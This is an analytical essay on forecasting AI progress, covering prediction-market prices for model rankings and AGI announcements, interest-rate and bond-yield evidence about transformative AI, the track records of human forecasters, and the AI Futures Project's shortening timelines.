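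A skill score near zero can therefore mean either that the AI has no useful information or that AI traders have already moved the price to reflect its information. The second possibility might explain a little of why Vaticinus Research found no growth since 2024 in the information that models add to prices, but only a little, because AI traders have little reason to compete over ForecastBench's crowd forecasts and play-money prices.

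An exchange could distinguish the two explanations by barring AI traders from a random half of its new markets for a fixed period and privately recording the AI's forecasts in both halves. The difference between the two halves' Brier scores for prices at the end of the period would measure what AI trading contributed. If prices in the markets without AI traders also moved toward the private forecasts, AI trading would only have sped up a correction that people were already making.

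If Brier scores vary by about 0.2 from one market to another, the experiment would need about 3,200 independent markets in each half for an improvement of 0.01 to be two standard errors above zero. The exchange would also have to exclude every AI trader it could identify. If it excluded only one company's program, similar programs might make the same trades, and the experiment would then show no benefit from that program even if AI as a whole had greatly improved the price. People could still ask a chatbot for a forecast and place the trade themselves, so the experiment would probably underestimate AI's full effect.

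## Forecasting AI progress with markets and AI forecasters

Traders can bet on which company's AI model will lead a ranking next month, or on whether a company will announce human-level AI within a few years. They can't easily bet on whether AI will transform the economy, so economists have tried to infer investors' views on that from interest rates. Prices are a weaker guide to what traders believe when the event is further away.

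The example prices and volumes in the table come from Struct's *openai announces it has achieved agi before 2027* (which tracks Polymarket's trading), Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?*, Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?* (which shows Kalshi's prices), and The Information's *When Will We Reach AGI—And Other Prediction Market Bets*. AGI (artificial general intelligence) means an AI roughly as capable as a person.

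| Question | Market and date | Price | Amount traded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will Anthropic have the best model at the end of June 2026? | Polymarket, June 2026 | 85% | $1.82 million |
| Will Anthropic be worth $1.50–1.75 trillion when it joins the stock market? | Polymarket, early November 2026 | 66% | $68,000 |
| Will OpenAI announce AGI by the end of 2026? | Kalshi and Polymarket, around the end of 2025 | 11–15% | $78,000 on Polymarket by June 2026 |
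| Will OpenAI announce AGI before 2030? | Kalshi, spring 2026 | 44% | – |
| Will AGI arrive before 2036? | Manifold, around the end of 2025 | About 50% | Play money |

One month's contract on the best model had 23 times as much trading as the AGI contract, which had only 504 traders.

### Rankings and release dates

On October 13, 2026, Polymarket's traders gave Google a 70% chance of having the best AI model at the end of the month, Anthropic 23% and OpenAI less than 1% (吳, 2026, *AI模型競賽白熱化 谷歌十月稱霸預測市場*). Meta's chance had risen from about 1.5% to 3.5% after it released new models. Only a bet on the first-place company pays out, so OpenAI's low price doesn't mean that traders thought its models were poor.

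A similar contract on Kalshi shows how much the settlement rules matter. It pays on whichever company leads the coding ranking of LiveBench, a public test of AI models, on December 31, 2026. 商傳媒's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic led by two points and that its contract cost nearly 60 cents. A panel of eight forecasters gave Anthropic a 35% chance and OpenAI 36.7%, partly because OpenAI had not yet released a specialised coding model in its latest series. The article calls the eight "experts" but doesn't name them, so readers can't check their record.

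The panel also gave a 9.5% chance to companies that have no contract on Kalshi. One of them, Abacus.AI, was already in fifth place. If such a company wins, all nine listed contracts pay nothing. If the panel is right, a forecaster who scaled the nine prices to add up to 100%, as is done with a bookmaker's odds, would overstate every listed company's chance by about a tenth.

An AI forecaster is at a disadvantage on questions like these because its training data ends months before the newest models appear, so it has to learn about them through search. It also competes with people who know the answer. *The Information* describes AI companies scrambling to stop employees from betting on confidential information, at a time when bets on OpenAI's latest model had reached nearly $10 million. A forecaster that reads only public news will probably do better at predicting rankings than release dates,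 because a company controls its own release date but not its competitors' scores.

It's unclear how accurate these markets are. Le's study of Kalshi, the most detailed on accuracy by subject, has no separate category for AI. The contracts settle every month, so someone could measure their accuracy fairly easily from public data.

### Announcements of AGI

Kalshi's AGI contracts pay if OpenAI announces that it has achieved AGI, whether or not anyone else agrees. OpenAI could announce it early for publicity, or build AGI and avoid the term. The price therefore combines a forecast about technology with a forecast about what OpenAI will say.

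In the spring of 2026, Solflare showed a 15% chance of an announcement before 2027, 26% before 2028 and 44% before 2030. These prices imply an 85% chance of no announcement in 2026 and an 11% chance of one in 2027, so if 2026 passes without one, the chance for 2027 is 11/85, or 13%. The same calculation gives about 13% a year for 2028 and 2029. Traders apparently thought an announcement was about equally likely each year if it hadn't already happened, whereas many forecasts of AI progress include a sudden acceleration.

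But the price for 2030 is only a rough guide to the probability, because traders discount payouts that are years away. If the exchange paid no interest and money earned 4% a year elsewhere, a price of 44 cents would be compatible with any probability from about 35% to 51%.

No long-dated contract on AGI has settled yet, so these markets have no track record. The contracts for the end of 2026 will soon settle, but one outcome is weak evidence of whether a price of 11% to 15% was right.

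### Bets on a transformed economy

Another problem with betting on economic transformation is that the transformation may change what money is worth to the winner. Suppose a trader thinks there is a 50% chance that AI will make everyone extremely rich by 2036. If that happened, an extra dollar would be worth only a tenth as much to the trader as it would otherwise.

A trader who bought Yes at 9 cents would gain 91 cents in the rich world, which would feel like 9 cents, and lose 9 cents in the ordinary one. Because the trader gives each world a 50% chance, they would break even at that price and would pay no more than about 9 cents. If the contract instead paid on human extinction, no price would be low enough, because nobody would be alive to collect.

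Prices can also overstate the probability. Someone who expects AI to take their job might value an extra dollar twice as much in that world, and would pay up to 67 cents for the same 50% chance. The price would then include a premium for insurance against job loss. An AI forecast of 50% could differ sharply from either price without using any information that traders lack.

### What interest rates should show

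Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, look at interest rates instead, because people have to decide how much to save and borrow long before anyone knows how AI turns out. In a standard model, the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) is

r = d + a × g.

Here g is the expected growth of people's consumption, d measures their impatience and a measures how much they dislike uneven consumption over time. People who expect to be much richer in ten years would like to spend some of that money now, so they save less and try to borrow more. The interest rate then rises until enough people are willing to lend.

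If d is 1% and a is 1, growth of 2% a year gives an interest rate of 3%. If AI raised expected growth to 10%, the rate would rise to 11%. A risk of extinction would also raise the rate, because people have less reason to save for a future they may not see. An extinction risk of 2% a year has the same effect as raising impatience (d) by two percentage points, so the rate would rise from 3% to about 5%.

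When Chow and colleagues first made this argument in an online post, 30- to 50-year real interest rates were far below 11%. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or investors were badly wrong. They also compared countries and found that real interest rates tend to be higher where people expect faster growth, although some earlier research on shorter-term rates had found a weak or negative relationship.

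Low long-term rates are stronger evidence against a near-certain growth boom than against a moderate chance of one. Suppose growth will either stay at 2% for 30 years or jump to 10% after the first ten. If the jump were certain, the 30-year rate would average 8.3%. With a 20% chance of the jump, the formula gives a rate of only about 3.6%, compared with 3% if there were no chance. The effect is small because a bond's price averages over both futures, and a safe dollar is worth far more in the future without a boom. Many other things can move long-term rates by half a percentage point, so investors could believe there is a 20% chance of a boom without anyone being able to tell from the rate.

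### Objections to the argument

One objection is that growth may not make people want to spend early. *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025, on the economics blog Marginal Revolution) points out that economic growth "is not really one thing". If growth means more of the goods people already have, an extra dollar will be worth less later. But if it brings new goods, such as a treatment that adds 20 healthy years, people might save more now to afford them.

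People who expect disaster may still keep their savings. Savings are useless if everyone dies but very useful if the disaster doesn't happen, and a cautious person might plan mainly for that possibility. Uncertainty about future income also makes people save more, which lowers interest rates.

The formula also treats everyone as one average person. If AI's gains go mostly to wealthy people who save a large share of their income, demand for safe bonds could rise and interest rates could fall even while the economy booms.

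*Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) strengthens the argument with a model in which households compete for wealth before the breakthrough, because their wealth at that point determines how much AI labour they will control. This competition raises one-year interest rates to between 10% and 16%, compared with about 3% without it. If the model is right, current rates suggest that few investors expect a breakthrough soon.

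These objections make it hard to use the level of interest rates to infer when transformative AI will arrive. It's easier to check whether rates move when there is news about AI.

### Bond yields around model releases

Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, examined how US government bond yields moved around the dates of 30 major model releases by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. According to the interest-rate argument, yields should rise if releases raise expectations of growth.

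Andrews and Farboodi checked whether this was chance by comparing the results with those from randomly chosen dates in the same years. They also used Metaculus's forecast of when general AI will arrive to separate good news about AI progress from bad. Yields clearly fell only around releases that were followed by a move to an earlier forecast date. That pattern makes it more likely that investors were responding to AI, and it remained when they dropped any one, two or three releases from the analysis.

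In the simplest version of the model, the average release lowered expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year. In the formula, with a set to 2, that drop lowers the interest rate by 0.098 points. The same fall in yields could instead mean that investors lowered their estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, either extinction or unlimited abundance, by 0.098 points. It would be odd for good news about AI progress to have either effect.

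There are several other explanations. One is that AI may enrich shareholders while leaving the buyers of safe bonds worse off. The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* argues that falling yields may not be bad news about growth. In work by the same researchers that Andrews and Farboodi cite, good news about AI improves the government's finances, which makes its bonds safer and lets it borrow at lower rates. A follow-up study, *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), found that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of open ones, whose weights anyone can download. That would fit the idea that the effect on yields depends on who receives the gains, since the profits from closed models go mainly to their owners.

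It is also hard to believe that an effect this large is permanent. Thirty permanent falls of 0.1 percentage points would lower yields by three percentage points, yet long-term US yields were higher at the end of 2025 than when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Either other news pushed yields up by even more, or much of each fall eventually reversed.

The study is reasonable evidence that bond investors pay attention to AI. It doesn't provide a probability to compare with an AI forecast, because the same movement in yields can reflect expectations of faster growth, slower growth or less danger.

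### How people have done on AI questions

In the summer and autumn of 2022, 169 people took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which asked superforecasters and subject experts about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Thirty-eight of its questions had settled by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, and much more accurate than educated members of the public. Both groups underestimated AI progress.

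Astral Codex Ten says AI experts have outperformed superforecasters at predicting the course of AI. That is compatible with the tournament's result, because experts could have been more accurate on the AI questions even though the two groups were equally accurate over all 38.

Some forecasters have instead overestimated the pace of AI progress. In 2025 the AI Futures Project, a research group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes far more capable than people within about two years. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measured progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the predicted pace, which they later revised to about 75%. At 75%, a year of predicted progress takes 16 months. They were grading their own work, but the result is fairly believable because it shows that their forecast was too fast.

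So neither a record of good forecasts in other subjects nor knowledge of AI has been enough to predict the pace of AI progress accurately. The two errors also came from different kinds of forecast. The tournament's participants were forecasting up to three years ahead, before ChatGPT's launch, while the *AI 2027* predictions in this comparison covered less than a year.

### When AI would match superforecasters

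Several groups predicted the same kind of AI progress on ForecastBench shortly before it happened, which is rare. In a survey published in February 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would beat the superforecasters' score on the benchmark. It surveyed superforecasters, the public and its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which includes AI scientists, economists, people from industry and policy researchers.

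| Forecast | Predicted date |
|---|---|
| Trend line, winter of 2025–26 | November 2026 for parity |
| Superforecasters' median | 2028 |
| Experts' median | 2030 |
| Public's median | 2033 |
| What happened | Likely parity by July 2026 |

The trend line comes from Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds. *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* reports that the best AI system trailed the superforecasters by 0.017 on the Brier score, and that the best AI score had improved by 0.015 in the previous year. At that rate, AI would catch up in a little over a year. The paper's 95% interval for parity ran from January 2026 to November 2027, so July was well inside it.

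The survey's medians look much worse, but the comparison isn't quite fair because the survey asked when AI would beat the superforecasters, and the July result fitted parity better than a lead. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* adds that many respondents doubted the test's value. Some noted that with so many AI systems entering, one would eventually beat the score by luck. Another expected the last improvements to be "brutally hard". Still, AI drew level within months of the survey, while the median expert had expected it to take about four years to get ahead.

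A simple extrapolation did best here, though one success can't show that extrapolation is generally reliable. Unlike forecasts of AGI, this one could use a score that the institute measured continually in the same way, and it had to project only about a year ahead.

Metaculus users seem to have underestimated the chance of a similar event. In July 2026 they gave a 15% chance that a bot would win the site's summer Cup. A bot was leading on August 20, though the standings weren't final.

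### The November 2026 timelines

On November 10, 2026, the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts sharply earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless AI companies deliberately slow down. At that point, a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

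Their main evidence is an estimate by METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as in the past. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues take this to mean that AI has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even their most aggressive model put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%. METR's range is wide, though, from 1.3 to 3 times the past rate. At the low end, AI would have sped up progress by a factor of only about 1.2, which would be much less surprising.

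They then used several methods to predict when the superhuman researcher would arrive:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Their full model, keeping only runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |
| Straight-line trend in AI's judgment about what to research | July or September 2027 |
| Trend in how much of Anthropic's research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Trend in how much staff say AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |

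The agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because they rely heavily on METR's estimate and on figures from AI companies. If METR overestimated the speed-up, or if staff exaggerate how much AI helps them, several dates would move later together. A market full of AI traders with correlated errors has the same problem.

In the spring, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that can replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported slightly shorter timelines and somewhat more confidence in them. The group's November update followed less than three months later. If a forecast already reflects the available information, its past changes shouldn't help predict the next one, as with prices in an efficient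 market. Three moves in the same direction are weak evidence of a problem, since that would happen by chance one time in four, and the group had previously moved its dates later too.

No exchange seems to list a contract on a superhuman AI researcher. Kalshi's 26% for an AGI announcement before 2028 dates from the spring, long before METR's estimate. Even a current price might not contradict the group. Suppose there is a 60% chance that some company builds a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, a 50% chance that, if so, OpenAI is among the companies that do, and a 70% chance that OpenAI would then announce AGI before the year ends. The chance of an announcement through this route would be only 21%.

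The closest price from the same month is Polymarket's for Anthropic's value when it goes public. In early November, traders expected about $1.7 trillion and gave only about an 8% chance of more than $2 trillion. If Anthropic had a 50% chance of being worth $10 trillion by 2028 and would otherwise be worth nothing, it would already be worth roughly $5 trillion before allowing for risk. Traders therefore don't seem to have expected other investors to price in the kind of future that the AI Futures Project thinks is likely.

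That is still only indirect evidence about AI progress. Competition could pass the gains on to customers, and governments could tax the gains or stop development. The group's forecast for a superhuman researcher assumes no deliberate slowdown, while investors pricing a share have to allow for one. The contract was also thinly traded. Yes on the most likely range cost 68.3 cents and No cost 37.3 cents, a spread of 5.6 cents.

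An AI forecaster could help here by estimating the missing probabilities, such as the chance of a deliberate slowdown and the chance that OpenAI would announce AGI if it had built it. Both estimates are needed to compare the group's forecast with a price.

### AI forecasts of AI

No one seems to have published a score for AI forecasters on questions about AI alone. The closest evidence comes from TimeSeek's science and technology markets, where every model was less accurate than the market price, but not all of those markets were about AI.

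A forecaster's general record is hard to apply to a question like whether the US and China will sign a treaty to slow AI, to which FutureSearch gave 1% and Preseen 2.2%. If the true chance of such events is 2.2%, it would take about 2,400 independent events before Preseen's lead in Brier score was two standard errors above zero, and there will be far fewer AI treaties than that. A good record on elections and interest rates doesn't show which forecast is better either, because past elections and rate decisions provide base rates, whereas no two countries have ever agreed to slow AI under cryptographic checks.

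Breaking the forecast into steps would make part of it testable. Suppose one system gives a 20% chance that the two governments open formal talks within two years, a 25% chance that talks would lead to a treaty, and a 20% chance that the treaty would include cryptographic checks. Multiplying these gives a 1% chance of a treaty with such checks. If another system gives the talks a 44% chance and agrees on the rest, its answer is 2.2%. The two systems then disagree only about whether talks will open, which everyone will know in two years. A reader can also judge the reasons for 20% or 44% much more easily than the reasons for 1% or 2.2%.

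### Many short questions

AI forecasters are probably most useful on large numbers of short questions about AI whose answers anyone can check. Examples include whether a company will release a model by March, what score it will get on a test, and whether a new data centre will open on time. Few of these questions have a busy market, and human experts are too expensive to ask every week. At FutureSearch's 60 cents a forecast, updating 200 questions every week would cost about $6,200 a year.

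Short-term questions can also expose problems in a long-term forecast early. If METR's estimate is right, the AI Futures Project's forecast of less than 4% for the speed-up has a Brier score of at least 0.92, close to the worst possible. It took less than three months to find this out, whereas the group's dates for superhuman AI would have taken years to test. Fifty such short-term forecasts would give readers a much better idea of how far to trust the dates.

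A program can also keep its forecasts consistent. The chance of an AGI announcement before 2028 can't be lower than the chance before 2027, and the chance of a treaty can't exceed the chance of talks. If METR publishes a surprising estimate, the program can revise every forecast that depends on it the same day. LEAP's respondents can't revise theirs between surveys, and prices in separate markets adjust only if someone finds it worthwhile to trade on each contract.

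Two hundred questions about AI would provide much less evidence of forecasting skill than 200 unrelated questions, because a single unexpected breakthrough could settle dozens of the AI questions the same way. A forecaster who happened to expect the breakthrough would score very well. Distinguishing skill from optimism about AI would take several rounds of questions, including some in which progress was slower than expected.

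A good record on forecasts made three months ahead would not show that the same system can forecast ten years ahead. Testers could get some idea of how quickly its accuracy declines over longer horizons by asking it the same kind of question three months, one year and two years before settlement. If its advantage over a simple trend line had disappeared at two years, readers would have little reason to prefer its date for AGI to anyone else's.
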